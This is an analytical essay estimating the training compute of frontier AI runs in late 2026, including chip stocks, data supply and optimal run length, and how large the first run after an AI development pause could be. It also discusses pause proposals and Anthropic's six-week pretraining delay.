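When a developer doesn't publish the size of a run, Epoch AI estimates it indirectly. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates, lists three of the methods. If the chips and the length of the run are known, the hardware formula gives the FLOP. If only the cost is known, dividing it by a rental price gives the number of chip-hours. The last resort is to compare the model's scores on benchmarks (standard tests) with those of models whose training compute is known.

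Epoch AI used the first method for Grok 4. Its estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is quite uncertain because the inputs are largely public statements from xAI, which are often vague. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also puts the cost of the run at around $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 250 million H100-hours, which at 35% utilization would give about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 6 × 10^26 in 8-bit. The two estimates agree, but this is weak support because Epoch AI derived the cost from the same estimate of chip-hours.

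Benchmark scores are the least reliable basis for estimating a model's training compute, because a better training method can raise them without any more computation. For example, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5.

In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) reports that no developer has disclosed the compute behind any of the recent leading models, and that nearly all of those from the past year lack even a crude outside estimate. The models without an estimate include Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's existing estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30. Ritchie adds that the companies already know the numbers, since they need them for reports to regulators, and could publish them in a day.

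*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates the size of the undisclosed runs from the power that leading developers had at the end of 2025, which it puts at 1–2 gigawatts each. Nesov guesses that about 300 megawatts of this went to the largest pre-training run, enough for 200,000 H100s. Running these chips for three months at 40% of their peak 8-bit throughput gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. He thinks a run of this size probably produced Mythos 5, and possibly GPT-5.5 too.

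The second clue is the OpenAI job on 75,000 GPUs that Araujo and colleagues described. Those GPUs provided about 190,000 H100e, close to Nesov's figure. If the job ran for 100 days at 35% utilization, it used about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, though OpenAI hasn't said how long it ran.

SpaceX said in May that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, in a stock market filing quoted by Willison (2026). A month earlier, the blogger alby13 (2026) relayed statements by Elon Musk that the site was training seven models at once, and that pre-training the largest, with 10 trillion parameters, would take about two months. Epoch AI's timeline puts Colossus 2 at about 560,000 H100e in early April. If all of them had worked on the largest model for 60 days at 35% utilization, they would have performed 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The real figure for those two months is probably well below that, because six other models were also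 in training.

These estimates are a little below the historical trend. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4× to 6×, so a run on trend one year after Grok 4 would have taken 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A reasonable guess is that the largest runs completed by late 2026 took between 1 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

### The number of chips in each pool

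Only installed chips can train a model, so the running stock matters more here than the sold stock. About 37 million H100e were probably running worldwide in early December 2026, or about 29 million if installation typically takes six months instead of three. If 72% of the 37 million are in the United States, as Epoch AI's customs estimate implies, the American stock is about 27 million.

Google held a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A quarter of 37 million is about 9 million. Google's TPU shipments have grown faster than the market since then, but its share may not have risen, because some of the new TPUs belong to investors who lease them to Anthropic.

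For a developer's fleet, OpenAI is the best example. It had 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.74 million H100e, at the end of 2025. Nesov expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 3–4 gigawatts at the end of 2026. The higher forecasts of 5–6 gigawatts, he points out, include chips that cloud companies use to serve the two developers' models to their own customers, and a developer can't train on those. If OpenAI reaches 3.5 gigawatts and everything it added this year was Blackwell chips, at about 0.83 kilowatts per H100e, then it has

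1.74 million + (1.6 million kilowatts ÷ 0.83) ≈ 3.7 million H100e

At 3 gigawatts it would have 3.1 million, and at 4 gigawatts 4.3 million.

Anthropic's spending suggests a fleet of a similar order of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would rent about 2.3 million H100e for the quarter. Anthropic probably pays less than that for its TPUs and Trainium chips, in which case its fleet would be larger.

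### The upper limit for each pool

In 100 days at 35% of its 8-bit peak, one H100e does

(1.979 × 10^15) × 0.35 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 6.0 × 10^21 FLOP

Multiplying this by the number of chips gives the size of the run. For comparison, the first row of the table shows OpenAI's 75,000-GPU job.

| Pool, December 2026 | Chips | Run size | Compared with Grok 4 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's largest published job | 0.19 million H100e | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 2× | Number of chips demonstrated |
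| Largest site (Colossus 2) | 1.48 million | 8.9 × 10^27 | 18× | Plausible |
| One developer's fleet (OpenAI) | 3.7 million | 2.2 × 10^28 | 44× | Only arithmetic |
| One hyperscaler (Google) | 9 million | 5.4 × 10^28 | 110× | Only arithmetic |
| United States | 27 million | 1.6 × 10^29 | 320× | Only arithmetic |
| World | 37 million | 2.2 × 10^29 | 440× | Only arithmetic |

The estimated run size depends heavily on the date of the inputs. In August, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100e, which would support a run of 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would support a run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, a little over half of today's worldwide figure.

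No developer is known to have trained a model on close to a million H100e, so even a run on all of Colossus 2 would be new. It counts as plausible because the chips are in one place and very similar, and SpaceX owns them all. The main technical obstacle would be hardware failures. At $2 per H100e-hour, the run would cost about $7 billion, 14 times as much as Grok 4's training run. Epoch AI estimated the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion in August, when it had a quarter fewer chips.

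Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site a year ago could complete more than 20 runs of that size a month in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilization, Colossus 2 could now complete more than 60 a month.

The estimates for the larger pools are hypothetical, because using a whole pool for one training run would mean stopping everything else it does. OpenAI would have to shut down ChatGPT and all its research for more than three months. Google would also have to stop serving its search and cloud customers. The US and world pools include chips from several makers on thousands of separate networks, controlled by competing companies and, in the world's case, rival governments.

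### What one company could realistically do

A realistic estimate has to allow for other uses of the chips, lower utilization and perhaps 16-bit arithmetic. The share of chips available for the run matters most, and there are several ways to guess it.

It seems reasonable to assume that a single developer's largest run gets about 30% of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power use splits roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. Nesov assumes that the largest run will get between a quarter and a third of a developer's power in the next few years, and GPT-4.5 probably used between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips. Google DeepMind gets somewhat less than half of Google's compute, so 30% of its share would be about 15% of Google's total. The table uses 60% for Colossus 2 because Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use the site.

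There is little evidence about what share of the two largest pools, the United States and the world, a single run could use. In its 2024 study of whether AI scaling could continue through 2030, Epoch AI assumed that one company could gather 10–40% of the available supply for a run. The table uses 10% for both pools because a joint run would disrupt many companies at once.

Utilization will probably also be lower in very large runs. It was 20–36% in Meta's test on 98,000 H100s, depending on how the run handled failures. The table uses an assumed utilization of 25% for runs within one company and 20% for runs across several.

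| Pool | Share in the run | Chips in the run | Utilization | Run size, 16-bit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site | 60% | 0.89 million H100e | 25% | 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP | Plausible |
| One developer | 30% | 1.1 million | 25% | 2.4 × 10^27 | Plausible |
| One hyperscaler | 15% | 1.35 million | 25% | 2.9 × 10^27 | Plausible |
| United States | 10% | 2.7 million | 20% | 4.6 × 10^27 | Plausible only in an emergency |
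| World | 10% | 3.7 million | 20% | 6.3 × 10^27 | Only arithmetic |

OpenAI's stock could support a run of 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP if the run used all of its chips. Using only 30% of the chips reduces this to 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Also assuming the lower utilization reduces it to 4.7 × 10^27, and training in 16-bit arithmetic as well reduces it to 2.4 × 10^27.

The last of these steps probably makes the estimates too low, since 8-bit training is probably common by now. According to Nesov, Nvidia seems to be counting on it, because its new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while the ratio for earlier generations was 2. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double the size of every run in the table, so one company could do a run of roughly 2 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP today. That is 4 to 12 times the size of Grok 4's run, but only about 1 to 6 times the likely size of the largest runs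 completed so far.

A company could do a larger run if it made that run its top priority. Using 80% of OpenAI's fleet for 100 days, at 35% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, would give 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI considered that share possible in its 2024 study. But OpenAI would have to cut off most of its customers, and the chips would need to work together across many sites, which nobody has demonstrated at that scale.

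The five pools differ 25-fold in the first calculation but only about threefold in the second, because a smaller share of the larger pools' chips is available for one run. The shares for the United States and the world are rough guesses, and a government with enough power and money could raise them. But a run much larger than one leading company could do by itself would take a very unusual effort.

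### How long can a run usefully last?

These figures all assume a 100-day run. A longer run does more FLOP with the same chips, but past some length it would be better to start later. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* considers a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the developer more time to train, but means starting with worse chips and methods.

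*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a reply to that argument, restates it in its simplest form. If the run starts at time *S* and has to end at time *T*, and *H*(*S*) is the amount of computation per dollar that the best chips offer at the start, the developer gets

computation per dollar = (*T* − *S*) × *H*(*S*)

If *H* grows exponentially at a rate *g*, this is largest when the run lasts 1/*g*. With hardware progress alone, *g* was about 0.28 per year, so the best run length was more than three and a half years. No developer trains for nearly that long, because training methods also improve, much faster than chips.

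Epoch AI's updated version assumes that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that chips do 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year:

*g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year

1/*g* ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The original study also included growing budgets, which give developers another reason to wait. If a developer couldn't upgrade its hardware during a run, the limit was less than three months. Epoch AI now gives this limit less weight because it thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a run already underway.

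An 8.6-month run would use 2.6 times as much compute as a 100-day run on the same chips. On all of Colossus 2, it would reach about 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP. The length of frontier runs has been growing by about 1.4× a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, though it could be as late as 2029. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. When runs stop getting longer, developers will need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

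The formula assumes steady progress and a developer with no competitors. Competition is a strong reason to finish sooner, and Epoch AI gives OpenAI's hurry to release GPT-5 as one explanation for that model's smaller run. If Musk's two months for the 10-trillion-parameter model is right, the largest runs may still be much shorter than the limit. Faster progress in methods also shortens the limit. At 6× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be under six months.

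### Is there enough data?

Bigger models need more text. Nesov assumes that about 200 trillion tokens of unique data are available for pre-training, perhaps half of it text and the rest images, audio and video. That is about six times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

How large a run this can feed depends on the best ratio of tokens to parameters. For mixture-of-experts models with eight times as many total parameters as active ones, Nesov puts it at 120 tokens per active parameter. He gets this from Meta's finding of about 40 for ordinary models and from other research suggesting that a mixture-of-experts model of this kind needs three times as many. Combined with the six-operations rule, the ratio gives

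training FLOP = tokens² ÷ 20

so 200 trillion tokens are enough for 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest runs may be reaching that size now.

Developers can still train beyond this point by going through the data more than once or by making the model larger than the ideal ratio implies. Nesov splits the shortage evenly between the two. A run of 8.9 × 10^27 FLOP on all of Colossus 2 would ideally have 420 trillion tokens, 2.1 times the supply. The developer could go through the data about one and a half times with a model one and a half times as large as it would otherwise choose. A run on the whole world's stock would ideally have 2,100 trillion tokens, which by the same split means a little over three passes.

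Nesov thinks this rule may hold for up to four or five passes, but he bases this on a loose reading of a single paper. A shortage of data therefore makes the extra FLOP less useful, though nobody knows how much less at this scale, but doesn't set a hard limit on any of the runs in the tables.

Epoch AI was more optimistic in 2024, estimating that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images, audio and video, would be available by 2030. That would allow runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The low end is 30 times as large as the run that Nesov's 200 trillion tokens could support without repetition. Nesov's supply is half of Epoch's low estimate, which reduces the run fourfold because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Most of the remaining difference comes from Epoch's lower ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which allows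 a much larger run on the same data.

The supply of data is also disputed. In a discussion of Nesov's article, one reader argued that the labs could have far more data than outsiders think, including code collected from users of their subsidized products. The reader added that a token of code may be worth only about half as much as a token of ordinary text. The labs don't publish the size of their datasets, so the dispute is hard to settle.

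Generated data could fill some of the gap. Models can write training text for other models, though Epoch AI notes that this makes run sizes harder to define, because it isn't clear whether to count the FLOP spent on writing the text. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers that can be scored, and the model produces the rest of the data itself. Before late 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months in 2025. At that rate, it would soon have made up most of a run. Good tasks take time and money to create, so their supply would limit a very large run that consisted mostly of reinforcement learning.

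### What would the diverted chips have earned?

Chips in a training run can't serve customers. OpenAI's revenue is now more than $40 billion a year (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Shutting down all of its products for 100 days to free up its chips would cost it about $11 billion in sales, and many customers would probably move to Anthropic or Google and stay there.

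OpenAI would likely take chips for a large training run from its researchers first. In 2025, about half of its compute went to research and development. If that is still true, a run on 30% of its fleet would use about 60% of the research chips and wouldn't affect customers, but it would slow the experiments that improve later models. A run on more than about half of the fleet would also take chips from inference.

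SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under agreements that run until May 2029, but either company can end them with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore get the chips back in three months. Using them for a 100-day training run would cost it about $4 billion in lost rent, plus the rent for any time the chips had no customer before or after the run.

Diverting chips is getting more expensive because demand for inference is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing by about 10× a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing by 3.4×. It calculated that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens per second for short requests to a trillion-parameter model. That is well above its rough estimates of demand, which ranged from 200 million to 4 billion. For the very long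 requests that agents make, the same chips could produce only 500 million tokens per second, which is within that range.

A developer with fast-growing sales will be reluctant to give up inference for a larger run unless it expects the new model to earn much more. But revenue also pays for new chips. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were signing deals for more compute. The two companies may find it easier to rent chips for a large run than to divert chips that are serving customers.

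### The 2024 forecast so far

In 2024, Epoch AI predicted that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s in 72 days with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and extended the trend of 4× growth a year. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama's, but Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double their speed, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's 27 megawatts, or around 6 gigawatts.

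More than two years later, most of these assumptions can be compared with what has happened.

| Assumption in 2024 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Largest run grows 4× a year, reaching about 1 × 10^27 FLOP by now | Known: 5 × 10^26. Probable: 1–2.5 × 10^27 |
| Chips do 1.28× as much per watt each year | Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 1.45 for an H100 |
| Training moves to 8-bit arithmetic by 2030 | Probably common already |
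| Runs get 20% longer each year | 40% a year since 2020, but no known frontier run close to 300 days |
| Single sites of 1–5 gigawatts by 2030 | Colossus 2 had 0.95 gigawatts of IT power in August |

The forecast has held up well. Power has grown faster than the central estimate, and energy efficiency is about on trend. Run length is the weakest point, since the forecast assumes runs much longer than any known run. If runs stayed at 100 days, the 2030 run would need about three times as many chips.

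A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP lasting 300 days at 35% of 8-bit peak would need about 11 million H100e. That is a little more than Google's estimated total today, 3 times OpenAI's fleet and 7.5 times Colossus 2. With four more years of growth, the number of chips shouldn't prevent such a run, though one company would have to pay for that many and gather them in linked data centers. Nesov starts from the power that one company is likely to control, and his estimates are slightly lower, at 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2027, 2 × 10^28 in 2028 and 1 × 10^29 in 2030. He doesn't expect a run of 2 × 10^29 until 2031.

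Epoch AI forecast what would be feasible, but developers haven't always done the largest run they could. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had kept using about 100 times as much compute for each generation as for the last. Instead, it used less compute than GPT-4.5. In September 2025, Epoch AI found that most of the best models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Developers were getting more from reinforcement learning, which still took little compute, than from larger pre-training runs.

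OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the training compute of its main models hardly grew. Epoch AI warned at the time that this left more compute available relative to the size of training runs, so training compute "could come back with a vengeance". Some compute overhang can build up without any pause if developers find better uses for their chips than one very large run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published the same month as that warning, still expected training compute to keep growing until 2030. The most credible reasons it gave for why this might not happen included tight regulation, a loss of investor confidence, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how developers make AI, such as automating much of the research.

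## How much would a pause enlarge the next run?

If developers stopped frontier training for a year while chip sales kept growing at their recent rate, the first run afterward could be about 2.5 times as large as the last one before the pause. After two years, it could be about six times as large. Both figures assume the new run uses the same share of the world's chips as the last one and lasts as long. Without a pause, runs would probably have grown at least as much in that time.

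### The overhang argument

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter collected over 25,000 signatures within five weeks, according to the forecasting platform Metaculus.

Compute overhang became a common objection to such a pause. Chip makers would keep making more and better chips during the pause, so a developer could do a much larger run as soon as it ended. Capability would then rise in one big step, and people would have no intermediate models to learn from about what goes wrong. In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already written in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that he preferred to develop very capable AI sooner, partly because there would be less compute overhang, which he expected to make progress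 more gradual. That September, the researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that lifting a pause could cause a sudden jump in capability.

Altman has since become more open to slowing down. In July 2026 he said that a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that companies might have to pace AI development so society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace.

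Some supporters of a pause also worry about the overhang. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, wants to slow AI down. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), it warned that a long international agreement could leave a lot of compute that wasn't being used to improve AI, and that progress could be extremely fast if the agreement then collapsed. The group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this. It considers the problem less serious for a pause by the United States alone, because it thinks such a pause couldn't last much longer than the year or so China would need to catch up.

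The history of other technologies provides little support for the overhang argument. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which progress stopped for a while and then jumped back to its old trend, and he found no clear example. This is only weak evidence about AI, because the wars and depressions that interrupt progress in many technologies usually cut off money and materials as well, while a pause that stopped only training would leave the chip factories running.

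### What the jump depends on

The hardware formula for the size of a run also gives the size of the jump. Dividing the first run after the pause by the largest run before it gives

post-pause jump = growth in the running stock × change in the share used × change in utilization × change in run length

The formula has no separate term for chip speed because H100e already includes it. The formula also assumes that developers use the same number format before and after the pause.

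The stock of chips grows during a pause, but developers can't store unused computing time. A developer that leaves a million chips idle for a year still has a million chips afterward and can't recover the lost year of computing. Companies could partly make up for this. The AI Futures Project points out that they could produce training data early and save it for later. They could also save money and use it to rent more chips when the pause ends.

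### How fast the chips would pile up

Suppose that a one-year pause had begun at the end of 2025, when chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e, and that they had sold 4.5 million of those in the fourth quarter.

| Chip sales during the pause | Sold stock after one year | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5× a year | 53 million H100e | 2.6× |
| Stay at 4.5 million a quarter | 38 million | 1.9× |
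| Stop | 20 million | None |

In the first row, sales rise by about 26% each quarter, from 4.5 million to 5.7, 7.1, 8.9 and 11.3 million. Epoch AI's totals are rounded, so sales in the last quarter of 2025 may have been closer to 4 million. If so, the stock would reach 49 million with growing sales and 36 million with flat sales.

The lower figure fits the earlier estimate that chip makers had sold about 39 million H100e by the end of September 2026. On the same trend, they will sell another 10 million in the last quarter, for a total of 49 million. If installation takes three months, about 39 million of these will be running at the end of the year. The next table shows how many would be running after a pause that starts at that point.

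| Chip sales during the pause | After six weeks | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5× a year | 44 million (1.1×) | 98 million (2.5×) | 243 million (6.2×) |
| Stay at 10 million a quarter | 44 million (1.1×) | 79 million (2.0×) | 119 million (3.0×) |
| Fall by half | 44 million (1.1×) | 64 million (1.6×) | 84 million (2.1×) |
| Stop | 44 million (1.1×) | 49 million (1.3×) | 49 million (1.3×) |

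The six-week figures are all the same because chip makers have already sold every chip that owners will install in that time. For the same reason, the running stock would grow by a quarter even if chip production stopped completely.

The growth rate of sales doesn't matter much for a one-year pause. The running stock would grow 2.3-fold if sales grew 2× a year, and 2.7-fold if they grew 3.3× a year. Over a two-year pause, the stock would grow 5-fold to 8-fold at the same rates.

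Even 6.2× is probably close to the upper limit for two years. At Colossus 2's current efficiency, 243 million H100e would need about 200 gigawatts, or well over 100 if chip efficiency keeps improving at the usual rate. Money may be harder to find than power. Epoch AI estimates that companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and that chips provide about 30% more computing per dollar each year. For sales in H100e to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to nearly double every year, to almost $4 trillion in 2028.

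### Share, utilization and run length

A developer probably gives its largest run about 30% of its chips. If it gave the first run after a pause 80%, that run would be 2.7 times as large. Extending the run from 100 days to 8.6 months, the limit Epoch AI calculated, would multiply its size by another 2.6. Utilization would more likely fall than rise, because larger runs break down more often and engineers would have had no smaller runs to practice on during the pause.

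The table combines these changes for a one-year pause with growing chip sales. The changes in share and utilization are illustrative.

| First run after the pause | Stock | Share | Utilization | Length | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the usual share, because customers keep the rest | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.25× |
| Same kind of run as before | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5× |
| Developer's top priority | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 5.4× |
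| Top priority for 8.6 months | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 14× |

Developers could already use more of their chips or train for longer, but they haven't because the chips have other uses and competitors are close behind. A pause would make the larger jumps likely only if it changed those reasons. Developers might rush to be first when it ends, which would favor using a larger share of their chips but training for less time. The 14-fold jump would also be less sudden than it looks, since the run wouldn't finish until almost nine months after the pause.

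If companies can still sell inference during a pause, serving customers will probably take up most of the chips that training no longer uses. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. To use those chips for training again, a developer would have to turn away paying customers or wait for contracts to end.

### Would the run be larger than without a pause?

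The first run after a pause can be much larger than the last run before it and still be smaller than the run developers would have reached by then without a pause. Suppose the largest run before the pause takes 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is within the range of likely sizes for late 2026. The table compares the first run after the pause with two projections of run size without a pause. One continues the historical growth of 5× a year, and the other is Nesov's forecast based on the electrical power that one company is likely to control.

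| Length of pause | First run after it | No pause, 5× a year | No pause, Nesov's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^27 |
| Two years | 1.2 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 |

The post-pause run is smaller in every case. Frontier runs have grown faster than the world's stock of chips because the leading developers have taken a growing share of it and trained for longer. If those trends stop during the pause, the extra chips alone can't make up the difference.

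A developer that made the run its top priority could reach 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP after a one-year pause, slightly above the historical trend. But the same effort without a pause would have produced a run at least as large, because a pause on training doesn't itself create extra chips. The run after a pause would be larger than the run without one only if the pause itself led developers to try harder, pool their chips or buy more of them.

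This is a good reply to the claim that a pause would bring very large runs sooner, but it doesn't answer Altman's and Belrose's worry about how suddenly AI would improve. If runs grew 2.5-fold over a year without a pause, there would probably be one or two intermediate models, and companies and governments could find some of the problems while the models were weaker. After a pause, the whole increase could come in one run. Whether that is worse depends on how well people use the extra time and whether they can learn what they need from existing models.

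### How the rules change the jump

The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal for a pause is to require companies to use their compute to serve outside customers or leave it idle. Companies would keep earning money from their chips and would have a reason to buy more, so the stock would keep growing. After the pause, the next training run's share of that stock would start from zero and recover only as fast as the developer could take chips back from customers.

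Such a rule has loopholes. A developer could pay an outside company to use its models to produce training data, then buy the data back. It could also save customers' conversations and train on them later. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data, and would have auditors inside the companies check chip use. Engineers could still make inference more efficient, which would make each chip more useful when the pause ended.

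A less strict version would reserve at least 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company must publish. That leaves 5% for everything that makes models more capable. Even if a developer put all 5% into one run, that would be a sixth of the usual 30% share. If the developer's total compute supply grew 2.5× a year, its largest run would return to its old size in about two years. Lifting the rule then would immediately allow a run six times as large, because the share could return to 30%.

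An international pause might start more abruptly. The AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation, countries might have to switch off most of their GPUs for a time because they couldn't quickly verify what the chips were doing. Those chips would have no customers when the pause ended, so developers could put a large share of them into one run. With preparation, engineers could modify chips to do only inference, which would reduce the jump in run size as long as nobody could easily undo the changes.

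The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much longer slowdown, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The stock could not keep growing 2.5× a year for ten years, because it would end up almost 10,000 times larger, but even much slower growth would leave a very large stock. The rules for chip production and for existing chips therefore matter far more over a decade than over a year.

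Halting chip production gives the smallest jump, since the running stock would grow only 1.3-fold however long the pause lasted. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in October 2023 that an ideal global pause would include a moratorium on making some kinds of computing hardware. After a one-year halt, half as many chips would be running as under continued growth, so later runs would be smaller too. But a halt would do much more harm than a pause on training, because it would hold back every other use of AI chips, from search to biology.

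Governments could instead let the chips accumulate and limit the size of runs after the pause. Suppose the first run could be no larger than the old record, and the limit then doubled every six months. On the first day after a one-year pause with growing chip sales, developers would have enough chips for a run 2.5 times the old record. The limit would grow 4× a year and the stock 2.5×, so the limit would catch up with the stock after about two years. Developers would then train the intermediate models that the pause would otherwise have led them to skip. But someone would have to enforce the limit after the pause, and it would not help if the whole agreement collapsed, which is the case that most worries the AI Futures Project.

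### Would companies keep buying chips?

The larger jumps all depend on companies continuing to buy chips that they can't use for frontier training. The drop in demand would depend on what the pause covers. Final training runs took only about 7% of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024, so banning those runs alone would remove little demand directly. All research and development took about half in 2025. If a pause stopped all of that work and nobody else wanted the chips, demand for the chips OpenAI uses would fall by about half.

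The indirect effect could be larger. Investors are paying for chips partly because they expect better models to bring in much more revenue, and a pause would postpone those models. The hyperscalers leading the construction already spend most of their operating profits on AI, and Epoch AI says rapid growth in that spending is not guaranteed after 2026, even without a pause.

Chip rents were already falling in late November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, wrote that Anthropic was handing back rented chips, that SpaceX had cut the rent for its Blackwell chips by almost 30%, and that investors feared a glut. Rents had risen by about 30% earlier in the year, so demand can evidently change within months. If a pause began during a glut, owners would have more idle chips to offer for the next run, but they would also order fewer new ones.

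A slowdown could improve developers' finances, however. They have to pay for successive rounds of research while also building enough capacity to serve customers. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, suggests that a coordinated slowdown could ease this pressure, though she finds no public evidence that this is why developers have called for one. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If it saved half of a budget that size during a one-year pause, it could rent 5 million H100e for 100 days at $2 an hour each. No supplier has that many to spare, and trying to rent them would drive up the price, but OpenAI could use the savings to rent a larger share of the stock than it had before.

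Lower investment would probably reduce the jump more than savings would increase it. If companies kept spending flat, the running stock would still grow 2.1-fold in one year and 3.6-fold in two, because each dollar would buy more computing. If sales in H100e fell by half, the stock would grow only 1.6-fold in one year, about a third less than with continued growth. The effect would also outlast the pause, because chip makers that had canceled new factories would need years to build them.

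### Anthropic's six-week delay

The best recent example of a pause is much smaller than any of these. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to work that includes alignment. Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

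The delay should hardly enlarge the run. The world's running stock grows by about 11% in six weeks. If Anthropic's supply is growing 4× a year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, it grows by about 17% in that time. The January run could be that much larger than the one planned for November, or Anthropic could keep the original plan and start later.

During a pause, the chips can do other work. A six-week pause frees up as much computing as 42% of a 100-day run. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use the chips for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Amodei's description of the delay doesn't rule this out. If that happened, the delay set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks.

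Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5–7% of its length. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The model simulates how quickly AI improves as it takes over more AI research. The estimate is so low mainly because, in the simulation, only the pretraining run stops. Anthropic's researchers keep running experiments with the AI models they already have, so most progress toward the next one continues. The delay also happens only once. If all research and development stopped for six weeks, the delay would be close to six weeks. The estimate covers only the postponed run, so it leaves out any effect of moving staff to safety work.

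Rules that apply to every new AI model have a much larger effect in the same forecasting model. Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland projects that doing this throughout the period of rapid automation would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. The delays are limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

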